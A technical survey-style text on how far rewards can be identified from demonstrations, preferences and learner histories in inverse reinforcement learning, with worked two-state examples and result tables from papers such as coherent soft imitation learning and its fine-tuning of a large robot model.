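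The more common risk is choosing the wrong features. If managers also care about the size of their firm, and size is not one of the features, the fitted weights will partly reflect that preference. With many states and few features, the observer can often tell that something is wrong because the equations do not hold exactly.

### Rewards that change rarely or share a few features

When the reward can change at every step, a deadline is no longer enough to identify it, because a task of T steps leaves nT soft values undetermined. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* considers two ways of limiting the changes.

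The first approach is to look for the reward that changes least often. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, finding the longest final stretch that one constant reward can explain, then repeats this from just before that stretch. Checking whether a constant reward can explain a stretch involves only linear equations, and a bisection search keeps the number of checks small.

This greedy procedure uses the fewest switches possible. Whether one constant reward can explain a stretch does not depend on the soft values of the states at its end, because adding the same shaping term at every step of the stretch compensates for any change in them. Making a later stretch as long as possible therefore cannot create extra switches earlier. (The printed proof adjusts the reward only at the last step, which would stop it being constant, but its conclusion is correct.)

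The theorem guarantees the smallest number of switches, but not the true switch times or the true reward. In the experiment, an agent acted for 50 steps in a 5 × 5 grid with a reward that changed five times. The table shows how well the recovered stretches between switches matched the true ones over ten random rewards. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and random guessing would average 0.

| Trajectories observed | Agreement score | Switches found (true number 5) |
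|---|---|---|
| Exact policy known | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.88 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 | 0.39 | 1.1 |

These are very large numbers for 25 cells and five actions. With fewer trajectories, the algorithm must allow for larger errors in the estimated policy, so a simpler reward can fit within them. The algorithm then reports too few switches, so a small number of switches is not evidence that the agent's preferences were stable.

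The second method assumes that the reward at every step is a combination of the same few features, which the observer does not know in advance. If the rewards at successive steps are the columns of a matrix, the rank of the matrix is the number of features needed. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so the method minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which tends to push many of them to zero.

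In the test, the agent's reward depended on being at home and being near water, with weights that drifted over time. The method recovered both features. Any pair of features can be mixed into another equally good pair, so the comparison first aligned the recovered features with the true ones. The test then used the recovered reward to compute policies for two new grids, one with added barriers and one with cells that are hard to leave. The next table gives the log-likelihood of correct behaviour under each policy, and values closer to zero are better.

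| Policy used in the new grid | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Earlier method for drifting rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Constant reward, maximum entropy | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Policy copied from the old grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The low-rank reward came close to the best possible result. The constant reward did worse than copying the old behaviour in both grids. Its method had been given the true features but wrongly assumed that the reward never changed. The low-rank method used the exact policy, so the comparison does not measure how well it would transfer with a limited number of demonstrations.

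### Fixing the payoff of one action

Econometric models of dynamic discrete choice usually assume instead that, in each state, the reward for one action is known. In Kang's account of Rust's bus model, this action is replacing the engine, whose cost the model specifies in advance. When no such figure is available, economists often set the payoff of a default action, such as doing nothing, to zero.

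Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that this is enough, and the argument is short. Let b be the chosen action in state s and r₀(s) its assumed reward. The reward formula for that action rearranges to

V(s) = r₀(s) − λ log π(b|s) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,b) V(s').

V is the only unknown here. There is one equation per state, and the equations have exactly one solution because γ is less than 1. The formula then gives the reward for every other action. The assumption supplies n numbers, exactly as many as were missing, so there is no rank condition, no free constant and no difficulty with exogenous variables.

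Kang calls assuming these payoffs "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because for any policy, some reward with those payoffs fits it. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The two remarks are compatible. Since such a reward always exists, the data can never contradict the assumed payoffs, but if those payoffs are wrong, the recovered reward will be wrong too.

For example, the agent with Reward 2 chooses evenly between A and B when γ = 0.9. Its true reward for staying is 0 at A and −0.1 at B, so an observer who assumes that staying always earns 0 is wrong only about B, by 0.1. Under that assumption, the equation gives both states the same soft value, 6.93. The formula then gives a reward of 0 for moving in either direction, so the observer recovers Reward 1 instead of Reward 2.

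Now suppose that the observer uses this reward to predict behaviour when every action has the opposite effect 20 per cent of the time.

| Assumed reward for staying at B | Inferred reward for moving from A to B | Inferred reward for moving from B to A | Predicted probability of aiming at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (correct) | 0.9 | −1 | 58.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | −0.9 | 1 | 41.1% |

All three rewards fit the original behaviour exactly, but they give different predictions of which state the agent will aim for in the new environment. The small mistake has a large effect because the agent could stay at B for ever. An error of 0.1 at each step adds up to an error of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 in the soft value of B, which carries over into the inferred rewards for moving. With γ = 0.99, the same mistake would change the soft value by 10.

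Some predictions are correct even when the normalisation is wrong. Suppose the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, and a known amount is added to the agent's reward for going to B. All three rewards then predict the same response, because they differ only by shaping terms for those dynamics, which still don't affect behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues that identifies other predictions of this sort. The normalisation matters most when predicting how the agent will respond to a change in the dynamics.

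Using an invoice to set the payoff of replacing an engine is better justified than assuming a payoff of zero for convenience, but the invoice may omit some costs. If replacing an engine also takes a bus off the road, and this costs more in winter, the true payoff varies with the season. An observer who uses the same figure all year will attribute the seasonal difference in payoff to the other actions.

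### Choosing a reward without claiming that it is true

An observer who cannot justify any of these assumptions may still have to act in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the methods for doing so into three groups. The first group picks any reward that fits the demonstrations, with no guarantee that it is close to the true one. The second chooses the policy that minimises the worst-case loss over all fitting rewards, which can be overly cautious and hard to compute. The third, which includes their own method, minimises the average loss over those rewards.

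A policy's expected discounted reward is linear in the reward function, so its average over many reward functions equals its value under their average. The observer can therefore plan with a single reward, the centroid, which is the average of the rewards that fit the demonstrations within some bounded set. The set must be bounded because shaping terms can be arbitrarily large.

The choice of reward set affects the answer. One option is the set of all rewards with entries between −1 and 1, weighted equally. Lazzati and Metelli show that the rewards that make one policy optimal can fill more of this set than those that make another optimal, so the observer would expect some policies more than others before seeing any demonstrations. They instead choose the set so that all the policies a demonstrator might show are equally likely beforehand.

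In the two-state example, the rewards that explain even choices come in pairs with opposite signs. If every entry must lie between −1 and 1, the centroid of these rewards is therefore zero everywhere, which is Reward 1. An observer who plans with the centroid will treat A and B alike, as did the observer who wrongly assumed that staying at B earns nothing. This observer does so without that assumption, because the centroid averages the rewards of agents who would prefer A in the new environment and agents who would prefer B. More demonstrations from the same source would not bring the centroid closer to the reward of the agent the observer watched.

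## Training with a shaped reward taken from a cloned policy

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) point out in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* that someone who teaches one robot one task usually has only one source of demonstrations, and they settle for a shaped reward. They want the robot to do the demonstrated task better than a copy of the operator's policy would, and they don't need to predict how the operator would behave elsewhere.

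A copied policy tends to fail because its mistakes compound. If it makes a mistake at 1 per cent of steps, it gets through 100 steps without one only 37 per cent of the time. A mistake may put the robot in a position that no demonstration covers, where the policy is likely to make more mistakes. With a reward, the robot can practise and learn to recover.

### Why a shaped reward is enough in the same environment

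As long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same, every reward that fits the demonstrator's policy ranks other policies correctly. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) uses the simplest such reward, which when λ = 1 is the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy.

The log-policy reward also predicts how the same agent would act at a different temperature or with fewer actions available. In the garage example, it predicts how the manager would act if overhauls were unavailable.

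The learner has only an estimate of the demonstrator's policy. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that errors in a cloned policy harm a reward taken from it less than they harm the behaviour of a learner that follows it. When the learner follows the clone, each mistake affects the states it meets next. The reward only scores one action in one state at a time, and the clone's probabilities are accurate near the states that the demonstrator visited.

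In their bound, the error from the initial reward shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, but it is multiplied by a factor C, the largest ratio in any state of the clone's visit frequency to the expert's. If the clone drifts into states that the expert rarely visited, C is large and the guarantee is weak.

### From a cloned policy to a reward

Coherent soft imitation learning, the method of Watson and colleagues, replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a prior policy p(a|s). The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of

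r(s,a) − λ log(π(a|s)/p(a|s)).

If the prior chooses evenly among k actions, this is the earlier objective minus a constant λ log k at each step. The earlier formula linking policy and reward then needs only one change, with π(a|s) replaced by π(a|s)/p(a|s):

λ log(π(a|s)/p(a|s)) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V(s') − V(s).

The right-hand side is the true reward r plus a shaping term whose potential is the soft value V. Both r and V are unknown, but the learner can compute the left-hand side from the clone and the prior. Watson and colleagues call the left-hand side the coherent reward because the clone is an optimal policy for it.

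The method has four steps.

1. Clone the demonstrator's policy, giving a probability for every action rather than a single best guess.
2. Define the reward as λ log(π(a|s)/p(a|s)), where π is the clone.
3. Use this reward and the demonstrations to train a critic, a neural network that estimates Q.
4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning at a temperature λ' below λ, using online or offline data.

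The second and third steps address a problem that made earlier attempts to combine cloning with adversarial methods fail. Those attempts started with a cloned policy but a random reward, and the policy quickly adapted to that reward and lost the behaviour it had copied. Xu and colleagues explain this by splitting the learner's shortfall into parts, including one due to the initial policy and one due to the initial reward, and cloning the policy reduces only the first.

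They tested the explanation on eight simulated control tasks. Starting with a cloned policy alone helped little compared with starting from scratch. Learning was faster and steadier when they also set the initial reward to the logarithm of the cloned policy. Their method then keeps revising the reward adversarially, whereas the basic version of coherent soft imitation learning leaves it fixed.

### Why the temperature has to fall

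The cloned policy is already optimal for the reward taken from it at the original temperature, so more training at that temperature would not change it. A small example shows what happens when the temperature falls.

Suppose a robot has four actions, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. In state D, which the demonstrations cover, the expert's action keeps the robot in D and the other three lead to state U. The clone takes the expert's action with probability 0.97 and each of the others with probability 0.01. No demonstration covers U, so the clone picks each action there with equal probability. One action in U leads back to D, and the other three keep the robot in U.

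With a uniform prior, the reward in D is log(0.97/0.25) = 1.36 for the expert's action and log(0.01/0.25) = −3.22 for each of the others. In U, the reward is log(0.25/0.25) = 0 for every action.

| Temperature during training, λ' | Probability of taking the action that leads from U back to D |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 98% |

At a temperature of 1, the expert's action in D earns a reward of 1.36, but the penalty for departing from the prior cancels all of it. D is therefore worth no more than U, and the robot gains nothing by returning to it. At a temperature of 0.5, the penalty cancels only about half of the reward, which leaves roughly 0.66 for each step in D.

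### Keeping the reward at zero in unseen states

The robot returns to D only because the reward in U is zero. Watson and colleagues want the reward to be positive for demonstrated actions, negative for other actions in the same states, and zero for every action in a state that no demonstration covers. If the reward for an arbitrary action in U were 5, the robot would learn to stay in U and repeat that action.

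With a small number of separate states, the clone can easily keep the prior's probabilities wherever it has no data, so the ratio of the clone's probabilities to the prior's is 1 and its logarithm is zero. A neural network instead extrapolates from the states it has seen. Watson and colleagues found that, outside the data, standard networks often drift towards the extremes of the action range. The logarithm then becomes strongly positive or negative without any data to support it.

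To solve this, they give the network a wide final layer of periodic functions, such as sine waves, with many frequencies. Near a demonstrated state the waves are nearly in step, so what the network learned there still applies. Farther away they fall out of step and cancel. For example, if the frequencies ω follow a standard normal distribution, the average of cos(ωd) is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two inputs. This is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. The influence of the demonstrations fades in the same way, and the policy returns to its prior.

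The network achieves this only approximately, partly because training also adjusts the frequencies. Watson and colleagues therefore added an optional correction that raises the reward on the expert's data and lowers it on the data the learner collects. They also found that penalising departures from a uniform prior made the network's policy unstable during the fourth step, so they penalised departures from the cloned policy instead.

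The zero is a design choice, and the demonstrations do not show that the expert is indifferent in unseen states. The expert may have avoided U because it was dangerous, or may never have needed to go there. The reward is the same in both cases, and it draws the robot back to familiar states.

Tasks that end when the robot succeeds need another adjustment. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the optimal policy if the process continues forever, but it can change it if the agent can end the process. If a robot earns 0.3 at every step before it finishes and nothing afterwards, then with γ = 0.99 it can collect a discounted total of up to 30 by never finishing. Watson and colleagues had this problem with manipulation tasks and solved it by subtracting an upper bound from the reward to keep the reward negative.

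### What more data from the same environment can teach

In the example, the demonstrations do not show which action leads from U back to D. The robot can learn this online by trying the actions, or offline from a record that includes them. Either way, what it learns about the dynamics can help it recover from a mistake.

Neither demonstrations nor data on the dynamics show why the expert stayed in D. The expert may enjoy being there, or may dislike it and stay for a later benefit. Practice and records can reduce errors in the estimated dynamics, and more demonstrations can do the same for the estimated policy. But even when the learner knows both exactly, the reward still has one free number per state.

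*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) makes the same distinction for experts who are optimal or fall short by a known amount. Its algorithms test whether a proposed reward is compatible with the demonstrations, rather than searching for the true reward. A reward is compatible if the expert's policy does nearly as well under it as the best possible policy.

Their guarantees for online and offline data concern how many samples the learner needs to estimate the dynamics. In both cases, halving the permitted error takes about four times as much data. With offline data, the learner also needs more samples when the data covers the environment more thinly, and it cannot collect new data to fill the gaps. More samples make the compatibility test more accurate, but the test still cannot distinguish between two rewards that are both fully compatible.

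Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about language models in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They ask why it helps to train a reward model on a fixed dataset and then train a language model online on that reward, instead of fitting the language model to the data directly. Passing the data through a reward model can lose information, and sampling from the learner's own policy adds no information about what people want. They prove that both approaches lead to the same policy under idealised conditions, mainly that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards.

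Swamy and colleagues note that the usual argument for online training is that the learner trains on its own mistakes and so learns to recover from them. They doubt that this explains much of the benefit for language models, which normally cannot delete a word once they have produced it. A language model's dynamics are also known in advance, because each new piece of text is added to the end. A robot has to learn from experience what its movements do, so it has more to gain from online training.

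Online training nevertheless works better for language models in practice. Swamy and colleagues find most support for the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. A simple reward is easier to learn from limited data, and it narrows the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. This cannot explain the gains from coherent soft imitation learning, because that method computes its reward from the cloned policy, so the reward is no simpler than the policy.

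### The first results

In 2023, Watson and colleagues first tested methods in small environments where the learner knew the dynamics exactly. One had a single starting state, a goal and a forbidden state with a large penalty. Each method learned without wind and was then tested with wind that pushed the agent off course. The table shows the average reward.

| Policy | Calm | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.237 | 0.052 |
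| Behavioural cloning | 1.237 | 0.002 |
| Coherent soft imitation learning | 1.237 | 0.044 |
| Generative adversarial imitation learning | 1.237 | 0.043 |
| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | 1.131 | 0.036 |

The cloned policy performed perfectly until the wind blew it into states that the expert had not visited. Coherent soft imitation learning recovered most of the lost performance and did as well as the best of the more complicated methods. The test shows that a policy trained in calm conditions had learned what to do when the wind pushed it off course. It does not show that the reward transfers to new dynamics, because the agents did not use the reward to plan for the wind.

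With online data, the method came close to the best existing methods on simulated walking and running tasks. Its advantage was clearer on tasks with a simulated robot hand, where it matched or beat cloning and the adversarial methods were unstable. On the hand tasks, it also learned faster than a standard algorithm given both the demonstrations and the true reward. Watson and colleagues attribute this to the cloned starting policy and to the shaped reward, which gives feedback at every step.

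The offline results were weaker, and no method solved the walking and running tasks with only a few demonstrations. The offline data had little overlap with the demonstrations, and the reward was set to zero in unseen states, so it gave useful feedback on only a small part of the data. An online learner can return to states where the reward is informative, but an offline learner is limited to the data it has. Performance became reasonable with more demonstrations, partly because the cloned policy was better.

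### Fine-tuning a large robot model

Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) applied the method to pi-0.5, a large robot control model from the company Physical Intelligence, in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*. They trained pi-0.5 on demonstrations of the tasks and then froze it, because reinforcement learning on billions of parameters would have taken too much computation. They also trained a much smaller network to clone the same demonstrations and took the coherent reward from it. The robot carried out the average of the two models' actions, and only the small network continued to learn.

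Earlier methods usually train the small network to predict a correction to the large model's action. Scherer and colleagues found that this produced a poor coherent reward. They think the small network learned the large model's errors instead of the expert's behaviour, so its log-probabilities barely separated expert actions from other actions.

The next table gives median success rates on six simulated tasks with a robot arm. ResFit is the strongest competing method, and "success-only reward" is a version with the same cloned small network but a reward that depends only on whether the robot has finished.

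| Task | pi-0.5 | pi-0.5 with 2,000 demonstrations | Coherent reward | Success-only reward | ResFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 84% | not tested | 96% | 82% | 96% |
| Coffee | 78% | 90% | 98% | 5% | 100% |
| Mug Cleanup | 68% | 76% | 80% | 10% | 94% |
| Threading | 14% | 2% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Nut Assembly | 22% | 54% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Hammer Cleanup | 98% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 98% |

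The paper's abstract reports success rates of at least 90 per cent on five of the six tasks, but these medians reach 90 per cent on only four, with Mug Cleanup at 80. The largest gain was on Threading, where the robot must insert one part precisely into another. The original model's approach varied too much just before insertion, and the fine-tuned version learned to line the parts up first. On Nut Assembly, a long task, the method made almost no progress, but it was the only kind of fine-tuning that did not make the robot worse.

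The success-only version did far worse on every task, which shows that starting from a clone was not enough. It differed in how it regularised the policy as well as in its reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

Scherer and colleagues also asked whether the effort would be better spent on more demonstrations. For the five tasks where they could generate them, they trained pi-0.5 on 2,000 demonstrations per task, ten times the original number. The extra demonstrations worked much better than practice on Nut Assembly but worse on Coffee, Mug Cleanup and especially Threading, where practice taught the robot something that more examples of success did not.

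A test on a real robot favoured practice more clearly. The arm had to push a cube along a track with a rounded tool that the cube easily slipped off. After 50,000 steps, or about 28 minutes of interaction, the robot succeeded almost every time. Pi-0.5 succeeded about half the time when given 50,000 additional steps of expert demonstrations instead. This was a single task, chosen to require constant correction, and practice should help most on tasks of that kind.

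The simulated robots got some information about the goal from the simulator, in addition to what they learned from demonstrations through the cloned policy. The simulator ended the task when the robot succeeded, and every reward before that was negative, so the robot could avoid further negative rewards by succeeding.

### Flawed demonstrations

The coherent reward favours whatever the demonstrator did often, including bad habits, so training at a lower temperature removes rare mistakes but reinforces common ones. Scherer and colleagues give hesitation as an example. Suppose an operator hesitates 60 per cent of the time before grasping an object, and hesitating does not affect what happens later. With an even prior, training at half the original temperature raises the rate to 69 per cent, and training at a quarter raises it to 84 per cent.

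Watson and colleagues could not predict when a clone would be good enough to supply the reward. In their 2023 experiments, the method solved some complex control tasks from a single demonstration, even though the clone alone was ineffective. But when a clone trained on many demonstrations could not solve a task, such as fitting a nut onto a peg using camera images, the method generally could not either.

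### The same reward under new dynamics

Better demonstrations would not make the coherent reward suitable for new dynamics. For example, the earlier two-state agent receives a reward 1 higher at B than at A, whatever action it takes, and goes to B 71.1 per cent of the time with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. With a uniform prior, the coherent reward is log(0.711/0.5) = 0.35 for the action that leads to B and log(0.289/0.5) = −0.55 for the one that leads to A.

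Suppose someone swaps the controls, so that "stay" moves the agent and "move" keeps it in place. An agent with the true reward would change its actions to keep reaching B. The coherent reward still favours the old actions, which now lead to A.

| Environment | Temperature | Goes to B under the true reward | Goes to B under the coherent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Original | 0.5 | 85.8% | 85.8% |
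| Controls swapped | 1 | 71.1% | 28.9% |
| Controls swapped | 0.5 | 85.8% | 14.2% |

The coherent reward produces the right behaviour at both temperatures in the original environment, but the wrong behaviour when the controls are swapped. Lowering the temperature in the swapped environment makes the behaviour worse.

The result at a temperature of 1 holds for any dynamics because the soft value under the coherent reward is zero in every state, as it is under the reward λ log π(a|s). The dynamics and the discount factor only multiply the value of the next state, so they have no effect. An agent trained on the coherent reward at the original temperature therefore behaves exactly like the clone in every environment.

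Practice in the new environment would not correct this, because the agent would learn how the swapped controls work and then use them to collect the wrong reward. Watson and colleagues mention that training additional networks could separate the true reward from the shaping term, as adversarial inverse reinforcement learning does. That would work in this example because the reward depends only on the state.

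## Reward models learned from other kinds of data

A shaping term can't be detected from an agent's demonstrations because each gain it brings is offset by a later loss. Other data can reveal the term only if they prevent the gains and losses from cancelling. People's judgements of short pieces of behaviour can do this, but watching an agent learn or adding a record of the dynamics can't.

### Comparing pieces of behaviour

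Instead of only watching the garage manager work, an observer could show the manager two recordings and ask which went better. Let a fragment ζ be a run of n consecutive steps, and let its return G(ζ) be the discounted sum of the rewards in it. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of such answers, assumes that

P(ζ₂ preferred to ζ₁) = exp(G(ζ₂)/λ) / (exp(G(ζ₁)/λ) + exp(G(ζ₂)/λ)).

This is the softmax rule applied to two returns, where λ measures how noisy the judge is. Multiplying the log-odds of the answers by λ gives the difference between the returns.

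A shaping term telescopes over a fragment as it does over a whole trajectory, but the fragment stops before the last part can fade away. The return changes by

γⁿΦ(end) − Φ(start).

Comparing two fragments that start in the same state but end in different ones reveals the potential. In the two-state example, Reward 1 is zero everywhere, and Reward 2 adds a shaping term with potential 1 at B and 0 at A. An agent with γ = 0.9 behaves identically under both rewards. A judge with λ = 1, however, could compare two fragments of equal length that start at A, one ending at B and the other at A.

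| Steps in each fragment | Prefers the one ending at B, Reward 1 | Prefers the one ending at B, Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 71.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 69.2% |
| 5 | 50% | 64.3% |
| 10 | 50% | 58.6% |
| 20 | 50% | 53.0% |
| 50 | 50% | 50.1% |

The two rewards are easy to tell apart using short fragments, but this becomes nearly impossible as the fragments get longer. For infinitely long trajectories, γⁿ falls to zero and only −Φ(start) remains of the shaping term. If both trajectories start in the same state, this cancels in the comparison, so the judge's answers give no information about the shaping.

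Skalse and colleagues worked out how much unlimited comparisons of each type reveal about the reward, when the reward may also depend on the next state. In the table, "start-neutral shaping" means shaping with a potential that is equal in every possible starting state. With a single starting state, every potential qualifies.

| What the judge compares | Judge's noise | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
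| Fragments | Bradley–Terry | Only the rewards for impossible transitions |
| Endless trajectories | Bradley–Terry | Start-neutral shaping and the rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Fragments | None | Impossible transitions and at least the reward's scale; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
| Endless trajectories | None | At least start-neutral shaping, scale and unreachable transitions |
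| Gambles between endless trajectories | None | Exactly start-neutral shaping, scale and unreachable transitions |

The first row is the strongest identification result in this subject because it determines the reward exactly, including the additive constant. It relies on comparisons that nobody would normally ask for, such as a single step against an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If all fragments have the same length, adding a constant to the reward changes every return by the same amount, so the comparisons can't identify the constant.

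A noisy judge is more informative than a perfect one, for the same reason that a regularised agent is more informative than a faultless one. A perfect judge shows which return is higher but not by how much. Suppose a one-step task offers either a sure reward of 1 or an even chance of 0 or 3. The gamble is better because it averages 1.5. If the 3 were 1.5 instead, the judge would rank the three outcomes in the same order, but the gamble would average only 0.75 and the sure reward would be better. Skalse and colleagues find that noiseless comparisons of trajectory fragments may therefore not determine the best policy in stochastic environments, even if the dynamics stay the same.

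### Preferences that no demonstration reveals

Comparisons can also reveal preferences that the observer could not learn by watching any number of agents, such as a liking for sunshine. The observer can show a judge two recordings that differ only in the weather. If sunshine adds 1 to the reward for a step, a judge with λ = 1 prefers the sunny recording 73.1 per cent of the time.

The courier's preference for shops over warehouses is just as easy to identify from one-step fragments. With two-step fragments and no discounting, it again can't be identified, because every fragment contains one shop and one warehouse. Skalse and colleagues don't settle what happens in general when fragments have a minimum or maximum length.

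These results assume that the judge counts only the reward inside the fragment. A person might reasonably prefer a recording that ends with the robot close to its goal, because of what would come next. Suppose the judge adds the discounted soft value of the final state, γⁿV(end). Shaping lowers V(end) by Φ(end), which cancels the γⁿΦ(end) in the return. Only −Φ(start) remains, so shaping no longer affects comparisons between fragments with the same start, and every entry in the table of percentages above becomes 50.

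An observer who doesn't know that the judge looks ahead will recover the wrong reward from such comparisons. The judge's answers fit r plus a shaping term with potential V. When the dynamics are deterministic, this shaped reward equals the log-policy reward, λ log π(a|s), which fails in new environments.

### One constant for each prompt

Developers of language models commonly train a reward model on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Let x be the prompt and y an answer, and treat the whole answer as one action. The model of the choices becomes

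P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = exp(r(x,y₂)/λ) / (exp(r(x,y₁)/λ) + exp(r(x,y₂)/λ)).

If the same number b(x) is added to the reward for every answer to a prompt x, it cancels from this formula. Even unlimited comparisons therefore leave one constant per prompt undetermined. For example, if two answers score 2 and 1, people choose the first 73.1 per cent of the time, and scores of 102 and 101 would give the same percentage.

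The constant changes the score of every answer to a prompt by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how the reward model ranks those answers. It also doesn't matter when training a language model to give better single answers. But it does matter if a developer discards all answers that score below 5, whatever the prompt, because the comparisons don't determine the constant for each prompt.

The constants matter more in a conversation, where an answer influences what the user asks next. Suppose a chatbot is trained to maximise its total score over several turns, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Two opening answers are equally good, but they prompt different follow-up questions, and the constant for one question is 1 higher than for the other. The chatbot will then give the answer that leads to the higher constant 71.1 per cent of the time, although nobody expressed a preference for it. Comparing whole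 conversations from the same opening would correct this.

Comparisons of whole answers also do not show which part of an answer earned the reward. In a three-step solution with a total reward of 1, either the first step or the last might earn all of it. These two reward functions differ by an undiscounted shaping term whose potential is zero at the prompt and at every finished answer. The term does not affect the ranking of finished answers but changes that of half-finished ones, so a search that abandons unpromising solutions early could abandon the wrong ones.

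### Watching a learner improve

A demonstrator who is still learning provides a series of policies instead of one. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) asked whether an observer could infer the reward from the improvements between policies and then do better than the learner had so far.

In this model, each improvement starts with the learner computing Q₁(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s and then following its current policy π₁, including the entropy bonus. Its next policy, π₂, applies the softmax rule to these values.

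Under that rule, λ log π₂(a|s) equals Q₁(s,a) minus a number that depends only on the state. Shaping shifts Q₁ in exactly this way, so λ log π₂ is itself the Q-function of π₁ for some shaped version of the reward. Call that shaped reward r̄. The Bellman equation for following π₁ then reads

λ log π₂(a|s) = r̄(s,a) + γ E[Σ_b π₁(b|s') (λ log π₂(b|s') − λ log π₁(b|s'))].

The sum is −λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π₁ from π₂, a measure of how much the two policies differ. Rearranging gives a formula for a reward in terms of two successive policies:

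r̄(s,a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + λγ E[KL(π₁(·|s') ‖ π₂(·|s'))].

When the learner stops improving, the divergence is zero and the formula reduces to the familiar λ log π(a|s).

For example, suppose the reward is 1 higher at B than at A whatever the agent does, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. A learner that starts by choosing A and B equally often will go to B 71.1 per cent of the time after one policy improvement. The formula gives a reward of −0.25 for going to B and −1.15 for going to A. The inferred reward therefore depends only on the action, although the true reward depends only on the state. The two rewards differ by a shaping term and a constant.

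Jacq and colleagues prove that shaping leaves every improvement unchanged, whatever policy the learner starts from, so observing further improvements does not narrow down the reward the way a second discount factor does. In the two-state example, a learner that starts by choosing each action with equal probability never changes its policy under Reward 1 or Reward 2, so a record of all its policies would not distinguish the two rewards. The successive policies count as a single source because they all share one discount factor and one set of dynamics.

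Assuming a different learning method does not help identify the reward either. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer looks for a reward that explains how the learner adjusts its policy parameters. If the learner follows the exact gradient of its expected reward, shaping does not affect these adjustments, because it changes the expected reward of every policy by the same amount.

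Learning from a learner's history has practical benefits because the observer needn't wait for an expert and can see from the learner's early mistakes what to avoid. Jacq and colleagues tested this approach in a small gridworld where the best achievable score was 5.68. From two exactly known policies, which scored −19.7 and 0.72, their formula produced a reward that led the observer to a score of 5.68. When they also assumed that the reward depended only on the state, they recovered the true reward up to a small constant.

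They then gave the observer only 1,000 samples from each policy and an incorrect temperature, 0.7 instead of 0.3.

| How the learner improved | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|
| As the model assumes | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than three of the four learners. On a scale where 0 is the performance of the learner's first observed policy and 1 is that of its last, the observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three simulated robot tasks and −0.99 on the fourth, a hopping robot. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the hopper fell over so often early in training that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding. They also stopped the learners before performance peaked, which made a score above 1 easier to achieve than it would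 be with an expert demonstrator. The observer always acted in the learner's own environment, so these tests could not have revealed an error due to shaping.

People may not learn by such a simple rule. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) first assume only that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average shortfall per step goes to zero. They prove that no method can then guarantee more than finding the best actions, which an observer can do by predicting that the learner's latest choice is the best one. Their second kind of learner chooses by the softmax rule, using estimates that gradually become correct. With one state, its choice frequencies determine the reward if the observer fixes the sum of the rewards in advance. With many states, the guarantee covers the Q-values, which combine immediate and future reward.

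### Adding a learned model of the dynamics

Hospitals and car makers often can't let an algorithm experiment, but they may have a large record of actions, mostly by non-experts, and what happened after them. In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) use such a record to learn a model of the dynamics, then use that model to fit a reward network to expert demonstrations.

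1. Train several neural networks on the record, each predicting the next state and how uncertain that prediction is.
2. Set a penalty U(s,a), which is more negative where the networks report more uncertainty.
3. Improve a policy inside the learned model, where it earns the current reward plus the penalty plus the entropy bonus.
4. Raise the reward along one of the expert's trajectories, lower it along one that the policy generated in the model, and return to step 3.

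The fourth step updates the reward by following the gradient of the likelihood of the expert's actions. The updates stop when the reward network can't distinguish the policy's trajectories from the expert's.

Where the record has few examples, a learned model may wrongly predict that an action leads to an excellent state, and a policy trained in the model will exploit the mistake. The penalty guards against this common failure by making such actions less attractive, but it can also distort the reward. Suppose the expert chooses evenly between two equally good actions, and the model applies a penalty of −2 to one of them because it is rare in the record. To reproduce the even choice, a sufficiently flexible reward network has to rate that action 2 higher. A policy later trained on this reward without the penalty, at λ = 1, would take that action 88 per cent of the time.

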